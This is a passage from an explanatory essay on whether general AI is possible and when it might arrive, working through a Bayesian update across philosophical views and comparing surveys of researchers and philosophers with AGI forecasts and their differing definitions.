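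| Impossible for any computer | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| A body and upbringing needed | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| No barrier in principle | 50% | 65% | 32.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 37% |

Now suppose that a new system does well at unfamiliar tasks. To take account of this, the person needs to estimate how likely such a result was on each view. Suppose they put it at 0.1 if general AI is impossible, 0.3 if it needs a body, and 0.6 if there is no barrier. They multiply their confidence in each view by the matching figure, then divide by the total so that the new levels of confidence add up to 100%:

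| View | Confidence × likelihood | New confidence | New product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible for any computer | 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 5% | 0% |
| A body and upbringing needed | 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 22% | 3.3% |
| No barrier in principle | 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 73% | 47.6% |
| Total | 0.41 | 100% | 51% |

The forecast rises from 37% to about 51%, but it depends at least as much on the guess about speed. If the chance of arrival with no barrier were 30% instead of 65%, the forecast would rise only from about 20% to 25%, even though the person would be just as confident that general AI is possible. LeCun would belong in the last row, but he might well choose a lower figure for that chance than someone who expects scaling to be enough.

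A defender of the impossibility claim may also dispute the likelihoods, saying that they expected success at these tasks and insisting on 0.6 in the first row as well. The forecast then rises only to 41%. This adjustment is legitimate if they stated that expectation beforehand. But if they make it after every success, no result short of general AI itself can count against their view.

Seeing a system cope with unfamiliar tasks would probably also make people expect faster progress. The calculation leaves out this effect, which should change the figures for 2035 too.

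### What researchers and philosophers believe

Surveys can replace some of these invented confidence levels with real opinions, but only roughly, because they seldom cover the positions directly. In the best-known result, 76% of the 475 researchers in the AAAI panel's survey thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 67% of the participants worked in academia and 53% in North America. The AAAI published the results in March 2025, so "current" refers to the methods of that time.

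This supports the methods claim, but not the claim that machines need bodies. Only 31% of respondents chose to answer the survey's questions about embodiment, or about 147 people if the total was 475. Of these, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Robotics researchers were presumably more likely to choose that topic, and someone can think embodiment is important for research without thinking that general AI requires a body. Since people could skip topics, the scaling question may also have had fewer than 475 answers.

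Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI, much as philosophers in this debate might, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that present methods are enough, and 26.2% that they might be. Only four respondents (3.9%) thought AGI impossible.

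In the same survey, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already exists, and another 43.7% expected it within five years, making 66% in total. Since 52.4% thought AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must have thought both that it needs one and that it is here or no more than five years away. They evidently didn't expect the need for a new idea to mean a long wait. However, the sample is small, and a news outlet's online survey may attract people with strong opinions.

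*What Do NLP Researchers Believe* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) analysed survey answers collected in May and June 2022 from 327 people who had recently published in language research, about 5% of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. This rose to 67% for a model that also had images or data from sensors and motors. So roughly one in six changed their answer when the model had something like senses, which fits Harnad's argument that meaning must be grounded in sensing and acting.

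The researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Two respondents could therefore agree on the facts about models but answer differently because one meant competence and the other meant a grasp of what words are about. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed about text-only models, compared with 31% in Europe. Opinions may have changed a good deal since, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about five months after the survey closed.

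Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict one another's answers. Only 17% agreed that scaling up established techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average respondents expected 47% to agree. Researchers who doubt scaling may therefore underestimate how many of their colleagues share that doubt.

Philosophers lean towards Searle on the Chinese room. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited, completed in October and November 2020. About 1,030 answered the question about the room. Of these, 67% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18% chose "understands", and the rest gave other answers.

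The wording makes this result hard to interpret. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* (2020) lists the options as "doesn't understand or understands", without specifying whether the question is about the man or the whole system. A defender of the systems reply could choose either option. In any case, many of the philosophers were open to machine minds. On a separate question, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it.

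The survey is poor evidence of what philosophers who know Dreyfus's sources think about machines. Bourget and Chalmers included no questions from outside the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking departments. When respondents named the dead philosophers they identified with, 34 chose Heidegger and 28 chose Merleau-Ponty, both phenomenologists, compared with 221 who chose David Hume.

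### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasters who give dates for "AGI" are often forecasting different things:

| Who and when | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | People can automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
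| The institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests that includes robotics | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

The two AI Impacts dates are the strangest pair, because the survey put the second event 56 years after the first, a far larger gap than the three years between the institute's experts and its superforecasters. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every task in every occupation, so the second event should soon follow the first. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says the researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording probably contribute.

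AI Impacts, a research organisation, published these results in September 2026. It invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, received replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 of the replies. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

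The year by which survey respondents saw a 50% chance of machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Korzekwa and others, who report the 2023 survey of 2,778 people, give a 50% date of 2116 for all occupations, which is also earlier than before. The philosophical arguments about bodies and symbols changed little between 2022 and 2024, while language models improved a great deal. Respondents were therefore probably revising their views about the speed of progress, although each survey also had a somewhat different sample.

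The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. This standard is demanding because it covers so many occupations, but it leaves out physical work, where Dreyfus and Brooks would expect machines to have the most trouble.

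The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and the median date of 2050 applies only if it does. Together, these figures give about a 40% chance by 2050. With the experts' 75% date of 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

Panellists were forecasting whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Somebody convinced by Searle could give a high figure because they expected colleagues to be impressed, while still denying that the machine understood anything. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the framing of a question put to the same panel, but a response points out that asking people about others' views can encourage honest answers.

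The panel's experts have been slow to anticipate some recent progress. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours in 2030. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, they would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months. AI Futures is mainly interested in when AI could take over building better AI, which might happen well before a machine could do every intellectual job. Alexander thinks the group has done some of the best work on how much this would speed up progress, but notes that even its members have low confidence in their answers.

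Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, defines a general AI system as one that can, among other things, pass a long conversational test and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that the robotics requirement could make this standard harder to meet than that of remote office work, and that the definition omits long independent projects and new scientific ideas. A machine might therefore do most office jobs before it met the definition, or meet the definition and still be unable to do those jobs.

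Metaculus's definition of general AI includes physical skill, yet its forecasters expect general AI 18 years earlier than the institute's experts, who had to consider only non-physical work. Requiring physical skill should make the date later, so the definitions alone don't explain the difference. As 80,000 Hours points out, Metaculus seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI, and they may be more inclined to expect general AI soon.

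Forecasters usually give a date without a philosophical reason for it. The institute's panel is a partial exception. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of panellists' written explanations of their forecasts. They found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. To find out how much of that disagreement is about minds and how much is about engineering, a survey could ask each expert whether general AI needs a body or a new architecture, how confident they are in that answer, and what date they would give if it turned out to be wrong.
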